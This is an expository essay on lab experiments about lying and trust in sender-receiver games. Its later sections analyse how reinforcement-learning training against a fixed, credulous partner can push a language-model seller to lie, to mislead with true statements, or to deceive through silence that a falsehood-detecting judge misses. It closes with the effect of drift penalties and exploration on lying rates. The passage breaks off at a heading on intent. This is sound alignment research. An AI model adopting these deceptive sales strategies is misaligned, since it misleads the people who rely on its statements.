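Wang and colleagues then scored each sender's gaze against each level's predicted pattern, correcting for how much of the screen that pattern covered. Five of the six senders classified at levels 1 and 2 scored highest for their own level. But eight of the nine senders scored highest for the level-1 pattern, including all three sophisticated ones, so the evidence that gaze distinguishes between levels comes from one person, a level-2 sender who scored highest for level 2. Senders also had a more mundane reason to look at the level-1 payoffs. The screen did not show *b*,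 so they had to work it out from the table, which they could do by comparing those payoffs. The gaze data are better evidence that people start from the truth than that they stop after a particular number of steps.

Pupils widen with mental effort and with emotional arousal. When *b* was 1 or 2, a sender's pupils just after her decision were 2 to 3 per cent larger for each unit of difference between her message and the truth. The effect was stronger in the version with fixed pairs. Bigger lies may take more effort or cause more guilt, and we cannot tell which from pupil size alone.

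### Reading the truth from a sender's eyes

Wang and colleagues asked how well someone could guess the true number from a sender's message and the rows she looked at longest. They did not use pupil size. They estimated a statistical model on a random two thirds of the rounds, used it to predict the true number in the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

| | Wrong guesses, *b* = 1 | Receiver's points, *b* = 1 | Wrong guesses, *b* = 2 | Receiver's points, *b* = 2 |
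|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual receivers | 58.5% | 87.5 | 77.9% | 80.9 |
| Message and gaze | 28.9% | 101.7 | 37.9% | 98.0 |

If receivers had used these predictions, they would have earned 16 per cent more when *b* was 1 and 21 per cent more when it was 2. These gains are about 60 per cent of the gap between what they actually earned and the maximum of 110.

A real receiver would probably gain less. The senders did not know that their gaze might be used against them, and Wang and colleagues expect that senders who knew would look at misleading rows on purpose. Hiding *b* also forced senders to study the payoff table. When *b* was displayed, the predictions closed only 44 per cent of the gap for the smaller bias and 24 per cent for the larger. The model was also fitted to some of each sender's rounds and tested on others, so the test does not show how well it would predict new senders.

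### Did lying pay?

In both countries, the best reply to the actual receivers was to exaggerate by two when *b* was 1 and to always say "5" when *b* was 2 (last row of the first table), so a level-1 sender lied too little.

Hsieh and Wang's counts for the three-number game make it possible to work out how much a lie was worth. The average payoffs they report imply that a sender earned 100 points if the receiver chose what she wanted, about 70 if he missed by one and about 20 if he missed by two. With *b* at 1, receivers responded as follows:

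| Message | Receiver chose 1 | Receiver chose 2 | Receiver chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| "2" | 54% | 43% | 2% |
| "3" | 15% | 67% | 18% |

When the number was 2, telling the truth earned about 44 points on average, while saying "3" earned about 68. Telling the truth earned so little because more than half of the receivers who heard "2" took it for an exaggerated 1. When the number was 1, telling the truth earned about 79 points, saying "2" earned 83 and saying "3" earned 90. Averaged over the three numbers, a level-1 liar earned 9 to 10 points more than a truthful sender, and a level-2 liar earned about 2 points more than a level-1 liar.

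Although each sender earned more by lying, senders as a group would have earned more if they had all had to tell the truth and receivers had known it. The receiver's choice would then have missed each sender's ideal by exactly *b*. In the three-number game, this would have given each sender about 70 points, compared with the 56 that senders actually earned. In the five-number game, it would have given her 90 when *b* was 1 and 57 when *b* was 2, well above what senders earned in either country. Kartik and colleagues' model implies that a sender prefers having to tell the truth when fewer than half of receivers are credulous. The responses to "3" suggest that credulous receivers were a minority.

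The size of the minority who take messages literally is harder to say, because it varied with the message. Only 18 per cent of receivers took "3" literally, but 43 per cent took "2" literally. The models usually assume that a fixed share of people believe whatever they hear, but these receivers seem to have been more suspicious of the message that a liar would be most likely to send.

Receivers earned 75.9 points, but they would have earned about 80 if they had ignored the messages and chosen 2 every time. The messages contained some information, but even a receiver who knew exactly how often each message went with each number could have earned less than half a point more by using them than by ignoring them.

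Noise was part of the problem. When the number was 3, senders at every level should have said "3", yet 17 per cent of messages named a lower number, which harmed the senders themselves. No level-k type understates the number, so in the model these messages can only be mistakes.

### Investment advice

Believing the message did pay in the experiment reported in *Do Liars Believe?* (Sheremeta and Shields, 2013). An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An adviser knows which it is and tells an investor either that it is good or that it is bad. The investor has $10. If he invests, he ends up with $18 if the investment is good and nothing if it is bad, while the adviser earns $13 either way. If he keeps his money, she earns nothing. Sixty students at Chapman University played once, and each decided what to do in both roles before learning any results.

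Investing without information is worth $9 on average, so in equilibrium nobody invests and advice has no effect. In the experiment, however, 67 per cent invested after hearing "good" and 15 per cent after hearing "bad". All but one of the students would have called a good investment good, and 60 per cent would also have called a bad one good.

When an adviser lied about a bad investment, the chance that the investor would buy it rose from 15 to 67 per cent. On average, the lie earned the adviser an extra $6.72 and cost the investor $5.17. An adviser who always said "good" earned $8.67 per encounter, more than the $6.50 she would have earned if everyone had known that she had to be honest. As in the seller game, lying earned more than binding honesty because the share of investors who believed the message (about two thirds) exceeded the share of investments that were good (half).

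Yet investors who believed "good" also made money. Given how students behaved as advisers, an investment called good was good 62 per cent of the time, so buying it was worth $11.18 on average, more than the $10 the investor gave up. Believing would have been profitable as long as fewer than about 79 per cent of advisers lied about bad investments. Advisers earned $7.27 on average and investors $10.33, compared with nothing and $10 in equilibrium.

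Investors who acted as if their adviser was honest were therefore not making a mistake, and they were not necessarily naive. A sophisticated investor who knew how many advisers lied would also have bought after hearing "good". Sheremeta and Shields found that students' average predictions of others' behavior were close to the truth.

The reported counts imply that 21 of the 36 students who lied as advisers believed the message as investors. A level-1 player does the same in the numbering where both roles respond to the level below, although a person who lies might be expected to suspect others of lying too.

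Level-k fits these results better than equilibrium does, but it could fit almost any split between honesty and lying or between trust and distrust, because honest advisers and trusting investors could each be at level 0 or level 2. It does rule out calling a good investment bad, which one student did, and investing after hearing "bad", which nine did.

### Does experience change anything?

Sheremeta and Shields' students had no chance to learn from results. People who play many times might move towards equilibrium as they discover that others lie.

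Wang and colleagues saw only a slight movement of this kind over 45 rounds. When *b* was above 0, correlations and payoffs fell a little. Senders spent about a third less time looking at the screen in the last 15 rounds than in the first 15, so they were deciding faster, but their messages changed little.

Hsieh and Wang found no consistent movement towards equilibrium. In the five-number game with *b* at 2, the correlation between the true number and the receiver's choice rose from 0.19 in the first ten rounds to 0.29 in the next ten, although equilibrium predicts zero. Receivers' average points also rose, from 76.7 to 80.1, so they may have been learning to use the messages rather than ignore them. In the three-number game the correlation fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10.

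Playing repeatedly with the same person seems to encourage honesty. In Wang and colleagues' version with 12 fixed pairs, a third of senders were at level 0, compared with one of the 17 in the main version. When *b* was 2, the correlation between number and message was about 0.5 in fixed pairs and 0.34 with changing partners. Some of the "level-0" senders in fixed pairs may have been honest strategically, to protect their reputation with a receiver they would meet again. The two versions also differed in whether the screen displayed *b*, so fixed pairing may not explain all of the difference.

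In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with privately known preferences sent messages to one receiver at the same time, choosing from a large number of messages instead of five. They exaggerated from the start, and increasingly over time, until communication broke down. A top message of "5" leaves little room for such escalation, so the short scale may partly explain why lying stayed stable in the five-number game.

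## Do people tell the truth and believe others because they reason little, or for other reasons?

Level-k models attribute both truth-telling and belief beyond what equilibrium predicts to people taking only a few steps of reasoning. But an honest message looks the same whether the sender expects disbelief or dislikes lying. There are several rival explanations, which differ in when they predict honesty or belief will disappear.

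- Few steps of reasoning: a sender tells the truth when she expects it to pay, so her honesty should change with what she thinks the receiver will do.
- Dislike of lying: a sender gives up money to avoid a false statement, even if nobody is there to be harmed. She would rather be vague than lie.
- Concern for the other's payoff: a sender is honest only if a lie would cost the receiver something. A close relative is guilt aversion, a dislike of disappointing what he expects.
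- Trust: a receiver believes by default, or because he likes to trust people, and does not ask what the sender stands to gain.
- Coarse reasoning: a receiver knows how often senders lie overall but not when they do it.

### Asking senders what they expect

Finding out what the sender expected the receiver to do is one way to tell strategic honesty from principled honesty. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) did this with 160 students in Hong Kong, who played in teams of two. Before choosing, teammates told each other what they expected the other team to do and why. The computer then randomly picked which teammate's choice counted, so each had a reason to explain their thinking properly.

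In the first game, the sender sees a colour and says "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The table shows the points each player earns.

| Receiver's choice | Sender's points if blue | Receiver's points if blue | Sender's points if green | Receiver's points if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In equilibrium, the receiver always chooses Z and earns 50. In the experiment, receivers earned 57.6 on average, so the messages conveyed some information. Given what senders said they expected the receiver to do, 85 per cent of messages were best responses. Senders expected the receiver to ignore the message, as equilibrium requires, in only 7 per cent of cases. Most often they expected him to take it literally. Research assistants who read the written explanations found concern for payoffs in 95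 per cent of them and a wish to tell the truth for its own sake in 6 per cent.

Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication, but the payoffs make it hard to rule out a dislike of lying. A self-interested level-1 sender, who expects receivers to take messages literally, does best to say "Blue" when the colour is blue and "Either" when it is green. Both messages are true, so this sender behaves exactly like one who dislikes lying.

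Better evidence comes from senders who acted against what they saw as their own interest. When the colour was green, 6 per cent of messages were truths that the sender expected to lose her points, and 24 per cent were lies that she expected to do the same. A dislike of lying would make such truths more common than such lies.

Receivers often missed what a vague message implied. Senders who said "Either" had seen green 92 per cent of the time, so a receiver who responded with Y would have earned about 74 points on average. The most common response was Z, which is right only if both colours are equally likely after "Either".

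The second game had no vague option. The sender announced which of two actions she would take, and then both players chose at the same time. The sender won if their choices matched, and the receiver won if they differed. Only 56 per cent of senders' choices were best responses to their stated expectations, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The reported shares imply that senders who expected to be believed lied a little under half of the time, while those who expected not to be believed lied at most a third of the time. Level-k predicts that senders lie more when they expect to be believed, but it also predicts that they will always lie in that case.

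Finally, each student privately rolled two computerised dice and was asked to report the lower number, earning more for a higher report. There was no receiver to outguess, but 28 per cent still reported truthfully, so some people evidently dislike lying. Another 58 per cent falsely claimed a six. It is less clear whether the same people are honest in games. Senders who were honest about the dice sent true messages in the colour game 89 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who lied about the dice. The link was no longer statistically significant when Lafky and colleagues analysed individuals rather than groups, but with 78 senders the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong link.

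To test whether senders cared what receivers earned, Lafky and colleagues told senders whether the current round would count towards the receivers' pay. In the colour game, 81 per cent of messages were true when it counted and 79 per cent when it did not. In the second game, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent, a larger gap but still not statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Uri Gneezy found that people lie less when a lie would hurt someone more, and Lafky and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes might have produced this effect in their games.

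### When honesty costs money

Telling the truth cost senders little in the colour game but a lot in the experiment in *Attempting to detect a lie* (Jawer, Nielsen and Weizsäcker, 2024). The sender knows which of two payoff tables applies, A or B, and names one of them to the receiver, who then picks A or B. If he picks the right one, he gets 12 euros and she gets 4. If he picks the wrong one, he gets 4 and she gets 12. If she thinks he will follow her message with probability *p*, she expects to earn 8(2*p* − 1) euros more by lying than by telling the truth, so a purely self-interested sender lies whenever *p* is above one half.

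Of the 251 participants, about half began as senders, and two thirds of those told the truth. Senders who thought the receiver would probably follow the message lied more often (42 per cent) than those who thought he probably would not (25 per cent). Still, 58 per cent of those who expected to be believed told the truth at their own expense. Even among senders who put *p* above 0.8, half were honest, and by their own estimates they gave up at least 4.80 euros on average. Careless choices would push the rate of truth-telling towards 50 per cent but not above it, so at least some of these senders probably disliked lying or told the truth out of habit.

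Jawer and colleagues also asked receivers how likely the message was to be true and what they thought the sender expected them to do. Senders who expected trust were more likely to lie, so a receiver who thinks the sender expects trust should suspect a lie. But receivers followed the message 72 per cent of the time if they thought the sender expected them to, and 60 per cent if they thought she did not. They were also more inclined to think the message true when they thought she expected trust.

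Guilt aversion could explain why a receiver follows a message that he thinks the sender expects him to follow. But Jawer and colleagues point out that it can't explain why he also considers the message more likely to be true, and that guilt should affect the sender more, since he is the one who might lie. Level-k models don't explain this much better. A level-1 receiver suspects a lie because he thinks the sender expects to be believed, and the models don't predict how someone would answer questions that go beyond his own level of reasoning.

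A general tendency to trust fits better, because a trusting person might give a trusting answer to every question. Jawer and colleagues speculate along similar lines. The tendency does not seem to be fixed. Only 51 per cent of receivers who had already played as senders followed the message, compared with 66 per cent of those who had not. Among those who had played as senders, there was also almost no correlation between following the message and what they thought the sender expected, although the two groups' correlations do not differ significantly.

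### Vague truths

A sender who moderately dislikes lying may lie if the only alternative is a truth that would lower her payoff, but tell a vague truth if she can. Forty-two students at Clemson University played a version of the five-number game in which equilibrium predicts babbling. Senders had to name a single number in some rounds, and could also name a range, such as "1, 2 or 3", in others.

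When senders had to be precise, only 15 per cent of messages were true. When they could be vague, they chose a range 45 per cent of the time, and 57 per cent of those ranges contained the true number. Most level-k models in which senders don't dislike lying predict that at most 20 per cent of messages would be vague.

Communication also improved when senders could be vague. The average gap between the true number and the message (or its midpoint, if it was a range) fell from 1.52 to 1.22, and the gap between the message and the receiver's choice fell from 1.30 to 0.98.

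A cognitive hierarchy model in which some senders will give up a moderate amount of money to avoid making a false statement fits these choices best if about 27 per cent of players are of that type. In this model, 32 per cent of senders use one step of strategic reasoning and 40 per cent use two, while 16 per cent of receivers believe whatever they are told. Honesty accounts for only part of the improvement in the model. Senders of all types who saw low numbers also switched from naming high numbers to naming ranges, which made the high numbers that senders still named more reliable. Receivers became more trusting mainly because they reasoned less.

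The same students took almost one fewer step of reasoning, on average, when the list of messages grew from five to eight, probably because the calculations became harder. This suggests that a person's level may not be stable even across slightly different games, although the estimates come from few people and depend on the assumed form of honesty.

### Misreading a sender's record

Suppose the same sender and receiver play 20 rounds, and the receiver learns after each round whether the sender's message was true. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth, and the rest are people who gain when the receiver is wrong.

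A sender could lie in every round if the receiver believed every message regardless of the past. But if he judges her by her record, she may do better to tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. In an experiment with this game, about 28 per cent of human senders did this, whereas equilibrium predicts about 14 per cent. They earned more than other senders, although in equilibrium all tactics in use should earn the same. Most receivers who had seen no lies in the first four rounds were not especially cautious in the fifth.

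Coarse reasoning can explain this. Suppose the receiver knows that human senders lie half of the time overall and assumes that they do so in every round. A human would then tell the truth four times in a row with probability 1/16. After four true messages, he calculates the chance that he is facing the computer as

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8.

He therefore expects a lie in the fifth round with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. But if a quarter of human senders plan to lie in that round and the others lie at random, the actual chance of a lie after four truths is 50 per cent. The receiver has updated his beliefs correctly, but from mistaken assumptions about how senders behave.

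The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lie half the time on average, which invites this kind of reasoning. However, in the first two plays of the game, people behaved much the same when receivers also knew what the senders wanted. A dislike of lying cannot explain these senders' behavior, since they told the truth when they lost little by it and lied when lying earned them the most.

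### Lies fitted to the listener

If a dislike of lying alone determined the size of lies, a sender would add roughly the same amount to the truth whatever her listener believed. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, tested this with a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten marbles and reports how many are red. If the receiver accepts her report, she earns a point for each red marble she reported. If he rejects a false report, she loses five points and he gains five, but he loses five if he rejects a true one.

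In the first experiment, 212 students played against a computer that they took for a person. After allowing for how many red marbles senders had drawn, their false reports averaged 4.8 red marbles when the box was 20 per cent red, 5.5 when it was half red and 6.3 when it was 80 per cent red. In the second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver saw only part of the box, while the sender saw all of it and knew which part the receiver could see. The mix that the receiver saw explained about 12 per cent of the variation in the lies, compared with 0.3 per cent for the true mix. Senders fitted their lies to what the receiver would find plausible, even when they knew the receiver was wrong about the mix.

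Receivers considered the sender's motives as well as the plausibility of her report. When half the marbles in the box were red, they were most willing to accept a report of 3.6 red marbles if the sender gained from red, and 6.6 if she gained from blue.

Oey and colleagues explain these results with a cognitive hierarchy, but its level-0 receiver rejects reports at random instead of believing them. A sender who expected random rejection would tell the biggest lie every time, so a sender who fits her lies to the listener must be reasoning further. The experiment therefore supports reasoning in steps, but not the assumption that level-0 receivers believe what they are told. It also differs from cheap talk because detected lies are penalized. Under the rival rules that Oey and colleagues considered, the sender ignores the listener, so the results do not rule out a sender who both dislikes lying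 and worries about being caught.

### When a bigger promise need not deceive

An inflated promise, like an inflated letter of recommendation, need not deceive anyone who knows how to read it. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues studied a game in which a sender makes a non-binding promise to give a receiver part of $10. If the receiver declines to play, each gets $2. If he plays, the sender divides the $10 as she likes. In a second version, two senders compete for one receiver.

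In Casella and colleagues' laboratory experiment, competition raised the average promise from $4.90 to $5.90 but had no clear effect on what senders gave, what receivers expected or how often receivers agreed to play. Without competition, a promise of $6 was rare and looked suspicious, and more than half of the senders who made it gave nothing. With competition, fewer than a fifth of the senders who promised $6 gave nothing, and receivers most often expected $5 from them.

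Senders who competed told more literal lies, but receivers had adjusted their expectations. A researcher who compared only promises and payments would miss this adjustment and conclude that competition makes people more deceptive. The typical receiver seems to have understood what the promises now meant without learning from past results, since nobody found out what senders had given until the experiment ended.

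Casella and colleagues explain the change with a model in which some senders always keep their word and others always give nothing. With one sender, a promise of $5 persuades the receiver, so an honest sender has no reason to offer more. With two senders, a higher promise can win the receiver over from a rival, but it also attracts dishonest senders, so the receiver may value a risky promise of $6 no more than a reliable promise of $5. Promises are persuasive in this model because some senders dislike lying. Guilt aversion alone would not determine which number people use to convey a given expectation.

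The change in meaning was not universal. Online receivers who saw a promise of $6 under competition most often expected the full $6. Even in the laboratory, 21 per cent of offers under competition were promises of $7, although the senders who made them gave little and receivers did not find them persuasive.

### How much of the level-k explanation survives?

People act on expectations that differ from equilibrium, and those expectations usually start from the literal message. Senders also lie more when they expect trust, which a fixed dislike of lying cannot explain. But honesty is a poor measure of how far someone reasons. In a game with two messages, a sender who tells the truth on principle looks like a level-0 or level-2 player, and researchers will classify her as one if their estimates ignore that motive. The level-k account explains receivers even less well, because receivers in Jawer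 and colleagues' experiment drew the wrong conclusion from what they thought the sender expected.

The reason people tell the truth matters most when the stakes change. In Jawer and colleagues' game, suppose that lying feels as bad to a sender as losing 4 euros. She lies only if 8(2*p* − 1) is above 4, which means she thinks the receiver is more than 75 per cent likely to follow her message. If the prizes were ten times as large and her dislike of lying stayed the same, she would lie at probabilities above 52.5 per cent. A purely strategic sender would lie above 50 per cent in both cases. An experiment with small prizes could therefore find many honest senders who would lie for more money, and a level-k model fitted to its results would not predict the change.

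The remedy for receivers' mistakes also depends on their cause. If people trust by default, playing the sender's part for a while may make them more careful. A receiver who reasons coarsely needs to know that a sender who has told the truth so far may be waiting to lie in the round that matters most. Telling him again how often senders lie will not help, because he already knows.

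## Is training against a fixed, credulous partner the same as best-responding to a naive receiver?

Human senders have to guess how far a receiver will believe them, but an AI system in training can find out by trial and error, because it may talk to the same simulated partner thousands of times. If that partner believes everything and never changes, reward should push the system towards behaving like a level-1 sender, who lies because she expects to be believed. This comparison depends on several conditions, any of which can fail, and it does not settle whether the system intends to deceive anyone.

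### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that earn high rewards become more likely. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is its next reply.

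Suppose a developer trains a language model to play the seller in the seller game. The model reads whether the item is good or bad and then calls it "good" or "bad". The buyer is a fixed partner, a second language model that the developer leaves unchanged throughout. The reward is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer version in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller can tell the truth about, lie about or leave out each of five facts, such as whether the house is big and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. In the formal model, the buyer takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, whatever the seller stands to gain, and the seller knows how the buyer decides. If ε is close to zero, the buyer is almost completely credulous.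 In the actual dialogues, the buyer was a language model with no instruction to suspect deception, and it may have been more sceptical than the buyer in the formal model.

### The argument

The case for treating the trained seller as a level-1 sender has six steps:

1. A partner whose behaviour never changes is, for the agent, part of the environment.
2. The policy that earns the most reward in that environment is therefore a best response to the partner.
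3. A credulous partner reacts to the message and takes no account of the agent's record of honesty.
4. In some situations, the reward conflicts with the partner's interest, so the agent earns more if the partner believes something false.
5. A lie that creates the false belief is available, and the agent tries it during training.
6. The best policy therefore lies in those situations, as a level-1 sender does.

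The first two steps follow from a theorem in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). If every other player's policy is fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose best policy is exactly a best response to the others. Averaging over the partner's reactions gives this single-agent problem. If a share *q* of buyers are credulous and the rest never buy, calling a bad item "good" earns *q* on average, as before, and calling it "bad" earns 0, so the buyers appear only as a number in the reward. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) computes best responses the same way, fixing the opponents to "absorb their behavior into the environment".

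The babbling argument fails here, as it does in Crawford's model, because the buyers don't adjust to the seller's strategy. Garrido-Merchán argues that informative communication cannot survive training unless it is an equilibrium, but that holds only if the listener adapts too.

He also makes the link to level-k explicit, writing that "training against a frozen opponent produces a level-1 policy by construction". His example is the guessing game, where level 0 picks a number at random. Extending the idea to lying is an inference that assumes the frozen partner behaves like the credulous level-0 receiver of communication games, and not every fixed partner does. In the reporting game, a fixed partner that subtracts *b* from every report is a level-1 receiver, so the best response to it is a level-2 sender's report of *S* + 2*b*. A fixed partner that ignores messages gives the agent no reason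 to lie.

### A fixed partner may remember

A partner can follow an unchanging rule and still punish dishonesty. Suppose the seller meets the same buyer ten times. He believes her until he finds she has sold him a bad item as good, and then he never buys again. Garrido-Merchán's theorem still applies, as long as the buyer's memory counts as part of the situation, but the best response is very different.

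The seller averages about 1.7 sales if she lies about the first bad item and 4 if she is always honest. Her best strategy is to be honest for nine rounds and call the last item good whatever it is, which averages 4.6 sales. A buyer who forgot each encounter would buy all ten items.

The argument therefore holds only if the partner is forgetful as well as fixed. A developer can create such a partner unintentionally by starting every training conversation afresh, because the partner then cannot hold lies from earlier conversations against the agent.

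A seller facing a forgetful, credulous buyer only has to compare two rewards, but deceiving someone who keeps a record takes more planning. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study opponents who respond to how often a player has taken each action in the past. The player can act one way for a while to shape an opponent's expectations, then switch and profit from the opponent's response. For one standard way of learning from the record, they prove that even approximating the best such plan is computationally hard in general.

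### When does a lie earn more?

Training against a credulous partner favours honesty when the agent and its partner want the same thing, as Sally and Rayco do when she prefers the job that fits her ability. Even in the seller game, the best policy is to tell the truth about good items, so a test that used only good items would not show what the model had learned to say about bad ones.

A lie can benefit the liar even when interests are only partly opposed. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) works out the best lies to tell human negotiators, assuming the negotiators want a fair deal and believe what they are told. In its example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values each fruit at $5. She values each apple at $10 and oranges at nothing.

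If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him everything else, so each gets fruit they value at $20. If she claims to like all fruit equally, a deal that gives her the apples and him the oranges looks fair, because each seems to get $15, but she actually gets $30.

Her lie is to claim the same priorities as his. Gratch and colleagues compared this lie with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two people's priorities over five issues, and it never hurt the liar. When the issues could be divided finely, it always helped unless the two sides had the same priorities. In that case her claim was true, and each side could gain only at the other's expense. These results cover only lies about how someone ranks the issues, so they do not rule out other profitable lies where interests are fully opposed.

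This work by Gratch and colleagues is close to the argument about AI training because they looked for the best strategy against people who believe what they hear, rather than for an equilibrium. But they calculated that strategy directly instead of training an agent to find it.

Lying earns less reward when the partner checks facts. If the buyer inspects the item in a share *c* of encounters and otherwise believes the seller, a lie about a bad item earns 1 − *c*. If he always inspects it, lying and honesty earn the same, so the seller has no incentive to prefer either. If he can check only some claims, lying about the others still earns more than honesty. For example, a buyer might be able to judge the size of a house from photographs, but not how noisy the street is.

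### Penalising falsehood

The developer can also subtract a penalty *F* from the reward whenever a judge, perhaps another language model, detects a false statement. If the judge catches a lie with probability *d*, lying to a credulous buyer earns 1 − *dF*. With a penalty of 2, honesty earns more if the judge catches more than half of all lies. But some lies may be harder to catch, and the reward then favours those.

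A penalty for false statements doesn't stop the agent from deceiving the buyer with silence. Suppose 60 per cent of items are good instead of 40, and the seller may say nothing. A credulous buyer who hears nothing goes by the prior odds and buys, so the seller can sell every bad item without lying. By Sobel's definition this silence is deceptive, because saying "bad" would have left the buyer closer to the truth. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of language models, also includes a car-sales test based on concealment and selective disclosure, and treats both as forms of deception alongside false statements.

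True statements can mislead too. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. A false statement can also make the buyer's beliefs more accurate. If a small house has many bedrooms, calling it big may lead the buyer to infer correctly that it has many bedrooms.

Abdulhai and colleagues therefore also penalise what a conversation does to the listener. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the distance between his beliefs and the facts after the conversation, minus the distance before it. This deals with misleading truths, but silence can still be profitable. Take a bad item that the buyer thinks is good with probability 0.6, and suppose that the developer subtracts *w* times the misalignment from the reward:

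- If the seller says "good", the buyer's error rises from 0.6 to 1, so she earns 1 − 0.4*w*.
- If she says nothing, his error stays at 0.6 and she earns 1.
- If she says "bad", his error falls to 0 and she earns 0.6*w*.

Any positive *w* makes silence better than lying. But honesty is the best choice only if *w* is above about 1.67, because silence leaves the buyer's false belief unchanged and so incurs no penalty.

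### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often add a different kind of penalty when they train a language model, to keep it close to the model they started from. Let π₀(*m*) be the probability that the starting model sends message *m*, and π(*m*) the probability after training. The training objective is then

average reward − β Σ π(*m*) log[π(*m*)/π₀(*m*)],

where β is the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it becomes large if the trained model often sends messages that the starting model rarely sent.

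The best policy multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(*m*) ∝ π₀(*m*) e^(*r*(*m*)/β).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by showing that any policy's score equals a constant minus β times its divergence from π*, so the score is highest when the policy is π* itself. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds it in statistical physics and control theory, and reports that researchers working on language-model training largely rediscovered it.

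Suppose the starting model lies about bad items 1 per cent of the time, so the odds of a lie are 1 to 99. If all buyers are credulous, it gains 1 by lying. With a penalty weight of 0.2, training should multiply the odds by e^(1/0.2) = e⁵, or about 148. The odds become 148 to 99, a lying rate of about 60 per cent.

| Share of buyers who are credulous | Penalty weight (β) | Odds of lying multiplied by | Best lying rate on bad items |
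|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| Half | 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| All | 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |
| Half | 0.1 | 148 | 60% |

(In the rows where half are credulous, the seller cannot tell which buyers are which, and the others never buy.)

Without the penalty, the seller's best policy is to lie every time if any buyers are credulous. The penalty makes the best lying rate depend on the share of credulous buyers. Halving that share has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight, because the best rate depends only on the ratio of the gain from lying to the weight. The best rate exceeds one half when that ratio is above log 99, or about 4.6.

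If all buyers are credulous and β is 0.2, a model scores higher on bad items by lying 60 per cent of the time than by always lying, even though every lie succeeds. Always lying earns 1, but the penalty for moving so far from the initial rate of 1 per cent is 0.92, which leaves a score of 0.08. Lying 60 per cent of the time scores 0.18, and staying at 1 per cent scores only 0.01.

This policy resembles the noisy choices in quantal response models, where better actions are more likely but not certain. If the starting model sent both messages equally often, the two formulas would be identical, with 1/β measuring how reliably a player picks the better action. The starting model usually favours one message, so the trained seller behaves like a level-1 sender whose errors are biased towards what the model did before training.

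As β shrinks, the penalised policy's payoff approaches that of the unrestricted best response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the penalised optimum falls short of the unpenalised one by at most β*H* log(1/*p*), where *H* is the maximum number of steps remaining and *p* is the starting probability of the rarest action. For the seller, with one step, β = 0.1 and *p* = 0.01, the bound is 0.46, which is almost exactly the actual shortfall.

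The same penalty weight can give very different results with a more honest starting model. If the starting model lies about one bad item in a million and buyers are wholly credulous, the best lying rate is 2 per cent when β is 0.1 and 99.8 per cent when β is 0.05. The drift penalty can therefore preserve honesty already in the starting model, but how well it does so depends heavily on the size of β relative to the gain from lying.

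### Lies that training never finds

Most methods train language models on replies that the models themselves have produced. A model that plays the seller and starts by lying about 1 per cent of bad items will almost certainly lie at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it starts by lying about one in a million, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't lie at all in 100,000 attempts. Even if the best policy involves lying, a model that has never lied can't learn from experience that lying earns a higher reward.

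The AI alignment researcher TurnTrout makes this objection more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the highest-reward policy, but only if it explores widely enough. A drug on the other side of the world might be extremely rewarding, but nobody has to go and try it. TurnTrout concludes that we can learn little about realistic agents from such theorems. The objection is weaker in the seller game because there are only two messages and the lie is an obvious one to try.

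Stopping training early can also leave a model lying less than would maximise its reward. In a simple version of the seller game with no drift penalty, training raises the log-odds of lying at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current lying rate. The log-odds therefore rise 25 times more slowly at a lying rate of 1 per cent than at 50 per cent, and the lying rate takes about three and a half times as long to go from 1 to 10 per cent as from 10 to 90 per cent. A developer who checked the model early in training might see little lying and wrongly conclude that the reward didn't encourage lying.

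*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that, with a drift penalty, an unfinished policy's reward falls short of the best possible by β times its divergence from the best policy. Suppose β is 0.2 and all buyers are credulous. A seller that has learned to lie 10 per cent of the time scores 0.07 out of a possible 0.18, so it still has a substantial incentive to lie more.

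An experiment that finds no increase in lying therefore counts against the prediction that practical training will reach the best response, but it does not refute the theorem about best responses. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), for example, reports no clear increase after training with a business-directed reward, but cautions that the result depends on how common the reward was and how much training took place.

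### Does the trained seller intend to deceive?

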